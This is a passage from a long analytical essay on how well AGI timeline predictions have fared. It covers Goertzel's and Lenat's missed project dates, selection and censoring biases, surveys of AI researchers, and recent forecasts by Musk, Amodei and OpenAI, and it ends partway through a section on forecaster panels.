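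The 2020 date for the whole field looks more like a real miss than the others do. By the late 2010s several well-funded laboratories had AGI as their stated goal, and in 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars in one of them, OpenAI, which sounds like a concerted effort. Goertzel could reply that the effort came too late. He had allowed about thirteen years, and thirteen years from 2015, when OpenAI's founders announced it, would be 2028. This is a reasonable reading of what he said, but it lets a forecaster choose the starting point after seeing the outcome. A grader who allows it should fix the starting point from the original wording, but "a concerted effort" is too vague for that.

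### His own system and other people's

In the table, all of Goertzel's dates from before 2006 are for his own system, and all of those since 2020 are for the field. He missed all seven project schedules that can be scored, though four of them were conditional. Of his field forecasts, the two for 2016 and 2020 failed and the other four are still open.

In July 2020, Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* reported Goertzel's view, from an interview at an OpenCog conference, that human-level AGI was five to twenty years away. This was the widest range he had given. In 2023 he gave a talk called "AGI is 5 Years Away!" at MindFest, according to the Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute at Florida Atlantic University. More recently, in TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, he said three to five years and added that this was about the same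 as Ray Kurzweil's estimate. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI for 2029, which places Goertzel's remark between 2024 and 2026.

Goertzel's estimates of the time remaining lengthened after 2001 and then shortened, rather than staying constant as the years passed. In 2001 he expected intelligent conversation within three years. His estimate was ten years in 2006, eight in 2013, and five in 2023. The long estimates in 2006 and 2013 suggest that he learned something from Webmind, and the shorter ones since then came when AI was visibly improving.

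Most of the changes after 2020 came from other people's work. Language models became far more capable, and optimism about AGI spread well beyond Goertzel's circle. Yet in the 2023 talk he argued that language models fall short of genuine autonomy. His predicted date relies on the general pace of progress, though he thinks the systems behind much of that progress aren't enough by themselves to reach AGI.

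This affects how to interpret his next result. If a laboratory builds AGI by 2028 out of little more than a larger language model, the date he gave in 2023 would be right, but he would be wrong about the method. If the successful system combines a language model with separate reasoning and memory of the kind he has proposed since the 1990s, he would deserve some credit for the method too, even if nobody on the team had used his software. If Hyperon gets there first, he would have kept a project schedule of some sort for the first time, though he would still have missed those listed above. If 2028 passes without AGI, a grader would count another missed forecast about the field, and this one has no funding condition in its title to excuse it.

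The March 2001 manuscript predicted a program that could talk intelligently about what it had read on the internet. On a generous view, language models could do this by about 2023, roughly nineteen years after the end of Goertzel's range. He was right that a computer would do it, but badly wrong about when it would happen and whose system it would be.

### Money, staff and engineering

Goertzel's explanations for the delays mostly concern money, staff and engineering. For Webmind, he emphasized money. An overseas media company agreed to invest in the summer of 2000 but pulled out after eight months of negotiation. Much of a replacement round then fell through because of a minor scandal involving one of the investors. He thought the company would have survived if the first deal had closed, and he wished he had asked for five years of funding in 1998, when investors were funding almost any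 internet company.

This explains why Webmind stopped, but it does much less to explain why it was late, since the early delays came while the company was growing. At one point it employed 130 people, and about 45 to 50 of them worked on the AI at its height. In his essay on the collapse, Goertzel wrote that "there wasn't really any way to speed up the progress" of the thinking machine, because the team had to learn by running into dead ends. If so, more money would have let the team continue longer, but it wouldn't have made the original schedule realistic.

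The engineering explanation is therefore the more informative one. Goertzel said that he had no experience of large-scale software engineering when he started, and that spreading the system over many machines was much more tedious than he had expected. He also wrote that it should have been obvious from the start that the job would take years. He misjudged his own project in the way the planning fallacy predicts. One of his programmers also underestimated the work. After being laid off, he went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine by himself and expected to need three months.

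The best excuse for Novamente's slow progress is its small staff. In early 2007 it had three full-time people, and Goertzel estimated that it was perhaps 40% complete after six years. Its customers wanted simple tools for finding patterns in data, and none would pay for a system that could reflect on itself. Outsiders can confirm some of this by counting a company's employees and seeing what it sells, but they can't confirm the 40% estimate in the same way. They also couldn't confirm the claim that Webmind was three-quarters complete, since Goertzel and colleagues made the full technical manuscript available only to selected people who signed a confidentiality agreement.

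The fraction of a design that has been coded is a poor measure of progress because it doesn't show whether the finished system would think. In his 2001 essay, Goertzel compared his team to engineers who have built a rocket and need only put on the nosecone. The skeptical investor in the essay has a good reply: "And then what? Then you'll have to rebuild something else." Goertzel's team had already had to rebuild once at Webmind, and he would have to do so again with Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon.

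OpenCog was easier to inspect because anybody could download the code. In an online discussion of the design, Goertzel wrote that he had no mathematical proof that it would reach human-level AGI and no rigorous calculation behind his time estimate. *From here to AGI*, another roadmap, by Goertzel and Yu, says that ambitious designs like this remained only partly built and not adequately tested. That makes it hard to say whether OpenCog missed its date because the idea was wrong or because nobody finished it.

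One explanation that Goertzel didn't emphasize is that he was doing too many things. Socrates (2010), in *Ben Goertzel on AI and the Singularity*, introduced him as chief executive of two companies and chief technology officer of a third. He was also leading OpenCog, chairing Humanity+ and a conference series, working as a research professor in China, and advising two other institutions, which brought the total to nine posts. Some probably took little time, and without funding for AGI he had to earn a living from other work. But his CV (Goertzel 2021), from after SingularityNET had raised its money, also lists leading positions at nine organisations. If lack of funds had been the only reason he divided his time, the number would probably have fallen.

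### After the money came

SingularityNET offers a rough test of the claim that money was the obstacle. Before 2017 Goertzel could say that nobody had paid for the work. Afterwards he led an organisation that had tens of millions of dollars and included AGI among its aims. The OpenCog milestone for 2019 to 2021 passed without human-level AGI. In July 2020, two and a half years after the token sale, Mind Matters described Goertzel as seeing money and infrastructure as the only real obstacles. His team then decided to rewrite OpenCog, much as the Webmind team had rewritten its core in 1999.

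On this evidence, the funding didn't visibly change the pace. In 2013, Goertzel estimated that human-level AGI was eight years away. After the money arrived, his estimate became five to twenty years, and it shortened again only around the time other people's language models improved.

This is far from a clean test, though, because SingularityNET had to build its marketplace with the same money, and the value of its tokens rose and fell sharply. Thirty-six million dollars is also very little compared with what the largest laboratories were spending, so Goertzel can still say, perhaps correctly, that nobody has tried his approach at the necessary scale. But an investor in 2007 who heard that Novamente could reach AGI in five years with "enough funding" would probably not have guessed that $36 million might fall short. A schedule that depends on funding needs to specify an amount, so that people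 can tell when the condition has been met.

Lenat's predictions are easier to judge than Goertzel's. Lenat stayed with one method and one main promise for almost forty years, and MCC funded the first decade in full, so his 1994 date for learning by reading was fairly tested. Goertzel changed systems several times, and each change gave him a new starting point and a new reason why the previous dates no longer applied. The changes were often sensible, since Webmind's code was too slow. In 2001 Goertzel complained that Cyc's developers had been at it "an awfully long time" and had little to show except a very big database. His willingness to abandon dead ends may be the better habit in a researcher, but it leaves fewer dates that were fairly tested.

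## Who makes it into the record, and how that skews it

Lenat and Goertzel both started long projects, publicly predicted the years in which they would reach their goals, and became well known enough that people remembered those predictions. Most AI researchers have done none of these things. Researchers who expect success soon are more likely to do each of them, so the predictions on record tend to be earlier than what the field as a whole expected.

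### From an opinion to a quotation

Selection begins when people choose what to work on, before they make any public prediction. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's timeline as depending partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other factors, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to work on AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is eighty years away has little reason to start a company to build it, and would have trouble raising the money. Project leaders' predicted dates will therefore tend to be too early even if the typical researcher's date is right.

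People who expect AGI to arrive late are also less likely to publish their predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that authors like to say surprising things, and that people worry more about an event expected in ten years than one expected in a hundred. The wish to surprise could also lead a few people who think AGI is centuries away to publish, so the unremarkable views in between are the most likely to be missing.

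Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser infers that Shannon did not expect human-level AI within the next few decades, a view that looks sensible now. But Shannon gave no year, so a dataset of predicted dates can't include his opinion. Muehlhauser thinks it possible that most early AI scientists were more skeptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about their views.

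Heads of laboratories can be silent too. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that primitive working models of an intelligent system seemed "not very far off". He was well placed to say how long it would take to bring such a model near human level, but he left that for "separate consideration". Such silence doesn't have to mean that someone has no opinion. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como where Michie, John McCarthy and other researchers predicted risks from their work while saying it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. Powell considers that claim disingenuous.

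Collectors also introduce bias when they record "AI by this date" as a prediction and ignore "no AI by this date". Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. AI Impacts found that the original collection of 95 predictions included the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. The collection also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. It left out the people who answered "much later" or "never".

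Even a careful collector can't always avoid this skew. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will probably write about something else.

People then choose which dates to repeat. Simon's "within twenty years" is famous, but few people quote Licklider's remark that his estimate of 15 years might be 10 or 500. Critics building a case against someone choose the worst examples, as Garfinkel admitted doing with Yudkowsky. This makes the person's average error look larger than it was. It can also make them look more certain than they were, because a hedged sentence is less useful to a critic.

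Successful projects tend to drop out of the record because people remember the success and forget the forecast. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook's account of R1, an expert system that helped configure computer orders and by 1986 was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. The passage doesn't include the schedule R1's developers had announced, and a reader has no reason to ask about it. If they kept to it, they belong in any fair sample of AI project leaders, and leaving them out makes leaders who missed their schedules look more typical than they are.

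Some omissions make leaders look better. The Webmind programmer who gave himself three months to build a thinking machine is on record only because Goertzel mentioned him. There were probably many small projects like his that nobody wrote about, with predictions at least as bad as Goertzel's.

### Why no AGI date has come true

Nobody can yet score predictions whose dates have not come. Statisticians call such data censored, and leaving it out can skew an average. Suppose an engineer switches on a thousand new light bulbs, stops the test after a year, and averages the lifetimes of the bulbs that have burned out. The average will be under a year however good the bulbs are, because it leaves out the bulbs that are still burning.

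Until AGI arrives, every prediction of the year it will arrive has either failed or not yet come due. A list of predictions that have come due will therefore show a 100% failure rate, whether the forecasters were good or bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about surveys, noting that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI itself.

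The same effect favors skeptics. In his *predictions scorecard*, Brooks dated many predictions "no earlier than" a certain year, and he marks each one correct if that year begins and the event hasn't happened. This is fair, but it means that a skeptic's AGI predictions that have come due are all correct until AGI arrives, just as an optimist's are all wrong. Both results are still guaranteed under a strict definition of AGI, but not under a loose one by which AGI exists in 2026.

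A missed prediction is still a miss when the data are censored. I. J. Good was wrong about 1978, and someone who had planned around that date would have been worse off. Censoring also doesn't excuse failed predictions about smaller results. Five of Goertzel's nine scored misses were for AGI or something beyond it, and anyone else who named those years would have missed too. The other four were for stages of Webmind, which could have arrived on time. Lenat could likewise have had 5 million entries by mid-1990. These intermediate dates are better evidence about the two men than their dates for general intelligence.

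### An invented field of equally good forecasters

An invented example shows how selection and censoring work together. Suppose that AGI will arrive in exactly 40 years. A hundred researchers each estimate the wait, and the middle estimate is 40 years, so the field is right on the whole. The estimates follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logs, so about two-thirds of the researchers estimate between 18 and 89 years. Only those who expect AGI in 15 years or less start a project to build it.

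The share who start one is

P(estimate ≤ 15) = Φ((ln 15 − ln 40) / 0.8) = Φ(−1.23) ≈ 0.11,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. So about 11 researchers in 100 become founders. Their median estimate is about 11 years, and every one of them misses, typically by 29 years. A historian who studied only the founders would find that AI experts expected AGI in about a decade and that it took nearly four times as long. The historian would be right about the founders and completely wrong about the field.

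The other researchers would not look much better for a long time. After 30 years, 36 of the 100 predicted dates would have passed without AGI. After 39 years, 49 would have, and someone could easily write an article about how the experts are always wrong. AGI would arrive the following year, on the median date. About five of the 100 researchers would have been within two years of the right answer, and they would probably be famous for it, although they were no more skilled than the others.

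Now suppose the field is badly biased, with a median estimate of 15 years when the true wait is still 40. Half of the researchers would then found projects. Their median estimate would be about 9 years, and all of their predictions would miss too. The founders' records would look much the same in both cases. The cases differ in how many researchers stayed out, 89 in the first and 50 in the second, but a list of founders doesn't include that number.

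The founders' dates still deserve little trust in either case. An investor who demanded results within ten years would make them even less reliable, since only about four researchers in the unbiased field would qualify, with a median estimate of about eight years. But in the unbiased field, the founders' misses don't show that they reasoned worse than their colleagues. They were as likely to err as everyone else, and they became founders because their errors happened to be early.

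The example assumes that differences between estimates are mostly noise, which may be too generous to real founders. Some of them may have made mistakes that their colleagues saw and avoided. The same selection argument is familiar from research on roads and railways, where costs usually exceed the forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg and his associates attribute the overruns to developers who deliberately misrepresent costs. Eliasson and Fosgerau, in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that overruns can arise even if forecasts are unbiased, because planners tend to build the projects that look cheap, and some of those look cheap only because of an error. Selection alone can therefore produce overruns, but this doesn't establish that it caused them in any given railway or AI project.

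### The poll of 1972

A survey avoids some of these problems because it also asks people who had not planned to say anything. The earliest known survey about human-level AI is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Michie reported in the same article. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of the answers were 20 years or less, 32% were between 20 and 50 years, and 42% were more than 50 years.

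Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 people who answered this question and gives their median as fifty years. Almost all later surveys had shorter medians, usually thirty to forty years. The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who would have said 35 years may have had to choose 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that little is known about how the poll was done, or even whether Michie ran it himself. Even so, the people polled did not expect AGI soon.

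Public statements from the period were much more optimistic. All six of the pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' edited collection were for less than 30 years ahead. Even if everyone in the poll who answered 50 years or less meant under 30, the chance that six people picked at random from the poll would all expect AI that soon is about 4%. Selection is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that opinion may have cooled by 1972, as most of the six statements came before 1971. But the statements came from a handful of the field's most optimistic founders, and the poll reached about ten times as many people.

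The original collection counted the poll of 67 people as a single prediction, giving it the same weight as one person's. Grace noticed that the collection also seemed to include the poll a second time by accident, under the names of two authors who had discussed it.

The poll also illustrates censoring, because the share of answers known to be wrong depends on when they are checked. When Grace wrote in January 2015, just over a quarter had proved wrong. The fifty-year answers came due in 2022, and if AGI had not arrived by then, nearly three-fifths of all the answers have now failed.

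Forecasters haven't always put AGI about twenty years ahead. The 1972 median was fifty years, and some later groups don't fit the pattern either. After Grace found the error in his earlier paper, Armstrong made a new breakdown in which 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers'. The 54% represents only about seven people, but predictions of about twenty years may be more common among people trying to build AGI than among AI researchers generally.

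### Three explanations for one gap

The best-known evidence of selection is the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Among statements made since 2000, the median year by which AI was more likely than not to exist was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The median was 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six other people, but one or two unusual answers can move the median of such a small group a long way.

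Eleven of the 13 AGI researchers (about 85%) gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. If the two groups held the same views, a split at least this skewed toward earlier dates would occur by chance about 3 to 6% of the time. So the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. AI Impacts found that it ranged from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty between the least optimistic. The statements were also made over a span of at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the gap arose because the AGI researchers made theirs earlier.

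Grace's three explanations (expertise, selection and the planning fallacy) would each produce a somewhat different pattern of dates. If AGI researchers have special knowledge, their dates might fall in a narrower band or avoid years that better-informed people would rule out. If selection is responsible, their dates should look like the earlier dates given by other researchers. If AGI researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take, their predicted waits might look like everyone else's shortened by some fraction, such as half. With so few people, all three patterns roughly fit.

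Other kinds of data might help, but better graphs probably would not help much. For each explanation, the table shows what one could expect to find if it were the only one.

| | Expertise | Selection | Planning fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date given before joining an AGI project | Similar to other AI researchers' | Already early | Similar to other AI researchers' |
| Change after joining | Becomes earlier as the person learns more | Little | Becomes earlier once the project is the person's own |
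| Date if the person's own project closed tomorrow | Little later | Little later | Much later |
| Accuracy on other teams' near-term results | Better than other AI researchers' | About the same | About the same |

Asking people how closing their own project would affect when AGI arrives is useful because people tend to judge other people's projects more realistically than their own. The question only works for people with small projects, because if the head of the world's largest laboratory said that closing it would delay AGI by ten years, that might be true.

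AI Impacts' edited collection mostly contains one date per person, so it can't be used to fill in the table. The explanations can all be partly right. Someone may join an AGI project because they are unusually optimistic, learn things there that outsiders don't know, and still underestimate the work. Grace found it hard to imagine that selection caused none of the gap, and that seems correct, because people choose their fields partly by what they think is possible.

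*Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers' predictions and those of other AI researchers as roughly the largest bias that selection could have caused between the two groups. Wishful thinking and the planning fallacy would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier, so selection would explain only part of the gap. However, this comparison uses other AI researchers as the standard, and they chose their field too. AI Impacts allows for several more decades of bias between AI researchers and the general public, but its evidence for this is the group of six.

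Two groups' forecasts can also differ when neither has an obvious claim to know more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a study of a 2019 survey, found that machine learning researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America. That difference alone doesn't show that either group forecasts better, and the same is true of the difference between AGI researchers and their colleagues.

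### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Wishful thinking might also make dates early. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned the joke about AI arriving just in time to save the forecaster's life into a law named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the year each person expected to be able to copy their mind into a computer with the year they would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched for everyone. But she did not keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how she chose them.

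Kelly then collected predictions of the singularity himself. In half of them, the predicted date came before the person would die, assuming they lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because a 40-year-old's prediction would count as confirming it if the date fell within the next sixty years, and many people expect AGI within sixty years for reasons unrelated to their own death.

If people expected human-level AI at the end of their own lives, young people would predict long waits and old people short ones, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation in the edited collection of predictions as r = −0.017, which is practically zero. This agrees with Armstrong and Sotala's earlier result.

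Maes may still have been right about predictions of mind copying. AI Impacts points out that mind copying could directly save a person from death, while human-level AI might not, so the hope would be stronger in her cases. People who announce that they will live on in a computer are also an unusual group of forecasters. For AGI, the result is some evidence against wishful thinking in general, but not against kinds unrelated to age, such as a founder's desire to see their company succeed within ten years.

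### Correcting the sample

The easiest way to choose the sample in advance is to use a list that somebody else made for another purpose, as Luu did in *futurist predictions* with Wikipedia's list of futurists. But people may get onto such a list by making bold claims. A list of everyone who received a certain kind of research grant, or who led a group at a certain conference, would depend less on what they had predicted.

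The compiler can then compare the leaders who gave dates with those who didn't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) provides a model from survey research. Its invitation didn't mention the subject, to avoid drawing replies disproportionately from people with strong views on AI timelines. Only 21% replied, and the researchers compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. The two groups differed little in seniority, citations, gender or country. For project leaders, the compiler could compare age, field, funding and project length. If the leaders who named dates mostly depended on private investors, the sample would be better evidence about fundraising than about AI.

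The compiler should account for silent and cautious leaders in the analysis as well as list them. A statement that AGI won't come before 2050 gives a lower limit, which the compiler can use without inventing a year. In the invented example, knowing only that 89 of the 100 researchers expected to wait more than 15 years is enough to conclude that the median was above 15, whatever the founders announced. If a leader is still alive, asking privately may be enough.

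Comparing public statements with surveys gives a rough estimate of the publication effect. AI Impacts compared survey medians with statements by similar people in seven cases. The survey median was later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and 2 years earlier in one. In the other three, it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts put the difference at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. Both figures are for medians several decades away, so they don't justify adding ten years to a promise due within months. The comparison may also understate the effect, because it counts the Kruel interviews as both survey responses and public statements.

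The question wording has to match too. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that researchers gave timelines 57% shorter when asked for the year by which AI would have a given probability of arriving than when asked for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. A difference like that could easily hide the publication effect or be mistaken for it.

Surveys can also be skewed by who doesn't answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on an expert survey carried out more than a decade earlier. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of AI research largely correct in hindsight, so his judgement would have been well worth including. The researchers then emailed 28 other people who hadn't replied and pressed them to respond. Three did, and all three expected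 HLMI earlier than the average respondent.

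## Comparing the record with other forecasters and with today's laboratory heads

Lenat and Goertzel each missed every date we can score, but how much that counts against them depends on how well others predicted. The useful comparisons are with the heads of today's AI companies, surveyed researchers and forecasters, and doubters who expected slow progress.

A comparison needs the direction of each error as well as its size. If a company head predicts something two years too early and a doubter predicts it two years too late, their errors are the same size, but a reader would adjust the company head's next forecast later and the doubter's earlier.

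### Elon Musk's dates for AGI

Elon Musk runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI. According to the website Boys Who Cried AI, he told the *New York Times* in 2020 that people were heading toward AI vastly smarter than humans, and that the time frame was "less than five years from now". That put the deadline in 2025. The site is unsigned, so someone should check the quotation against the interview.

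*Boys Who Cried AI* records a March 2024 post in which Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He gave a similar guess in an interview that April (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In May, a Google product head asked him how long it would be until AGI, and he answered, "Next year." Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reprinted that exchange in the last weeks of 2025, when Musk was saying that xAI might achieve AGI within a couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026.

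Musk predicted 2025 in both 2020 and April 2024, but he probably named a later year in between, because Morris wrote that Musk had accelerated his forecast in April 2024. A list of the dates he missed would not include that later year. On these quotations alone, he kept to 2025 for four years, as the time left shrank from five years to one, and moved the date only when it was about to pass. That would be better than always saying "five years from now".

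Boys Who Cried AI and Gizmodo treat the 2025 date as missed. The three statements from 2024 amount to one prediction. If AGI is defined loosely enough to exist in 2026, Musk was wrong by about a year, which is a small error for a prediction made in 2020 but a large one for a prediction made in May 2024. The period covered by his remark about 2026 runs until the end of December, though "as soon as" commits him to very little.

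### Dario Amodei and 90% of the code

Amodei's company, Anthropic, makes the Claude models. On 10 March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of the code. The first prediction was therefore due by 10 September 2025.

He did not say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all the code that anyone produces. On that reading he was wrong by a wide margin. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded after six months that the change had not reached the industry as a whole. When The Information put the question to Claude, the answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". That seems right, although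 a chatbot's grade may depend on the wording of the request. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a new study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions in American projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft had said the previous April that the figure for its own code was about 30%.

A more generous reading is that Amodei was talking about Anthropic. Redwood Research adopted this reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, about seven months after the prediction, and still doubted that it had come true. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the code company-wide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of merged code, meaning code the company had accepted into its products and tools.

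"More than 80%" could mean 81% or 95%. If the figure was still under 90%, Amodei's prediction was at least eight months past its outer limit, and the result had taken at least 2.3 times as long as he allowed. That is a poor result for a forecast about his own company, made six months ahead. Lenat's 1989 forecast was much further off, since reaching 5 million entries took at least eight times as long as he had allowed.

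Amodei was much closer about the direction and size of the change. The share of code written by AI was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A forecast in March 2025 that the share would be only 20% a year later would have risked less mockery than Amodei's, but it would have been less accurate.

People also disagree about whether to count lines of code. In an online discussion headed *Dario Amodei*, one grader marked the prediction "false in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines, because a short script can generate a great many of them. A reader replied that the number of lines is a fairly natural measure of how much code there is. The reader's interpretation is closer to what Amodei said, though the grader has a point about whether that number matters. The blogger John Gruber was more lenient. He had planned his Daring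 Fireball post *Claim Chowder* (2026) a year in advance, hoping for a laugh, but when he wrote it he guessed that AI might well have generated 90% of all the lines written that day. He faulted Amodei mainly for being facile.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company might totally fail to meet them. These are project schedules like those Lenat and Goertzel gave, but unusually specific in naming the month.

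OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, declared the first goal, a research intern, met "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that works under people's direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the claim is right, OpenAI kept a project schedule to the month, which Lenat and Goertzel never did.

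The announcement includes evidence that researchers' work had changed. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labor, where an agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July. But another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An intern may need help, but those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition, and OpenAI says that harder tasks need more steering.

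The bigger difficulty for a grader is that OpenAI defined the goal and declared it met in the same post. A year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had described a system designed to accelerate human research significantly. The original goal also called for the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips on which AI models run. To apply the October wording, a grader would need to know how much faster research was going and how much of the gain came from the intern. OpenAI reports that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but adds that its computing power had also grown a lot. News coverage such as Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* passed on OpenAI's claim and definition. A fair record would list the goal as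 met by OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI has kept March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher but changed what it expects to have by then. In October 2025 the goal was a fully autonomous system that could run its own research projects. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems in tandem with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) described this as backing away from the goal. In September OpenAI again wrote of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said it would work under human supervision.

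A record of dates alone would show no slip here, because both versions give the same date. If AI does 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028, the June version will have come true and the October version will have failed. The October version is the one to score because it came first. There is an innocent explanation for the change. Altman and Pachocki argue that full automation would be undesirable, and a company may drop a goal because it no longer wants the result. A grader can record that reason next to the miss.

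The table lists the company heads' predictions, with outcomes as of early October 2026. It includes two from Anthropic that are still open. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that AI systems will be doing AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined the company's forecast of "powerful AI", defined the term more precisely, and put the chance at about 6%.

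| Said | By | Result | Due | Outcome | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any one person | 2025 | Missed, unless the definition is loose and the grader allows a year | Boys Who Cried AI, Gizmodo |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of all code | September 2025 | Missed | ITPro, The Information |
| March 2025 | Amodei | The same, at Anthropic only | September 2025 | Probably missed; over 80% by May 2026 | Redwood Research; figure from Anthropic |
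| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not due; wording has changed | Nobody yet |
| Late 2025 | Musk | AGI from xAI | 2026 at the earliest | Open | Nobody yet |
| By 2026 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Not due | Nobody yet |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI research without people, 60% or more | End of 2028 | Not due | Nobody yet |

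Clark's forecast is the only one of these with a probability, so it will be the easiest to score. Taking his probability as exactly 60%, his Brier score will be 0.16 if the predicted event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys include researchers who have no company to promote. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported two surveys by AI Impacts and compared them with an earlier one. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for the arrival of HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

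| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Years ahead | Full automation of labor, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier between two surveys taken sixteen months apart. ChatGPT came out between those surveys. Kurzweil's life expectancy forecast drifted later instead, but such a large shift in the HLMI date suggests that it isn't very reliable either.

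The last column makes scoring harder. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same thing as HLMI, where machines could do every task better and more cheaply. In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, a gap that Grace and colleagues could not explain. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who named a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. If HLMI arrives in 2050, AI researchers' forecasts could be scored as almost exactly right or as more than sixty years too late, depending on which date is used.

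The surveys also covered narrower milestones, some of which AI has since reached. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps do this in 2023 and certainly by 2024, which is one or two years after the forecast rather than five. 80,000 Hours concludes that the researchers' estimates have historically been too pessimistic.

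This is probably right about 2022, but the longer comparison is more mixed. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, researchers later gave 15 a later date and only 3 an earlier one, even though their date for HLMI moved earlier. Some of this may be confusion about what AI could already do. Grace and colleagues kept every old task in the survey, including any they thought AI had mastered, and a respondent who didn't know that AI had mastered a task would name a future year. Changes in a forecast are therefore a poor substitute for checking whether AI has done the task.

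In 2013 Goertzel aimed for human-level machines by 2021. Three years later the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Goertzel's date will have been closer than theirs if the machines arrive before 2041, the midpoint. The comparison is rough, because HLMI is a stricter target than human-level thinking and his date depended on funding. Still, his nine misses don't prove that the people who ignored him had a better date.

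### Panels of forecasters

Forecasters with good records on political and economic questions have also given dates for AGI, and they disagree roughly as much as everyone else. 80,000 Hours collected several of these forecasts, all using a definition from the forecasting website Metaculus that includes some robotic skills.

- In 2022 a panel of 33 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on political events, gave a 25% chance by about 2048.
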